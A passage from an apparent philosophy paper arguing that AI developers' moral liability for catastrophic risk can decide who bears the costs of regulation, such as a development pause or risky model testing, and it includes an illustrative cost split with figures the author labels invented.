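A developer's responsibility for a threat can matter even if all force against her is forbidden, because it can determine who should bear lesser burdens. Preventing an AI catastrophe would involve many such burdens. Inspections cost money, a pause in development would reduce profits, and some people would lose their jobs. Liability to be killed matters only when someone has to die, so it is reasonable to worry that calling her liable in this sense makes no difference if no one may use force against her.

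A state can regulate people without showing that they are liable, since it taxes and inspects people who endanger nobody. Liability would help to decide how to share the costs of regulation. Suppose a government orders a pause and the companies demand compensation from taxpayers. If Frowe's motorist owes his neighbour for the fence and Bazargan's walker owes for the cabin window, though neither is at fault, then companies that took a known risk for profit have a weak claim to be repaid for stopping.

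Money is also easier to share than death, so we can divide the costs of a pause without deciding whether each person is above or below a bar. Suppose that a pause costs 100 billion dollars, and that we divide this among the groups in the earlier illustration according to each group's contribution multiplied by its degree of responsibility. The billion customers would owe about 34 cents each, the ten million chip workers and investors about 1,400 dollars each, and the 100,000 engineers about 860,000 dollars each, so a fair scheme would have to charge the engineers' employers instead. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the executives and the companies.

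Responsibility could matter in the same way when the burden is a risk. If testing a dangerous model puts someone at risk, it is fairer to expose the company's own staff, with their consent, than people living nearby. Kauppinen similarly thinks a self-driving car should put more of the risk on its owner.

McMahan ties liability to an actual threat, so he cannot justify making developers pay in advance simply by saying that they are liable. A government would have to appeal to the risk they impose, even though the harm may never happen. But it is much easier to justify making people pay for imposing a risk than killing them for it, and insurers and regulators routinely charge for risks.
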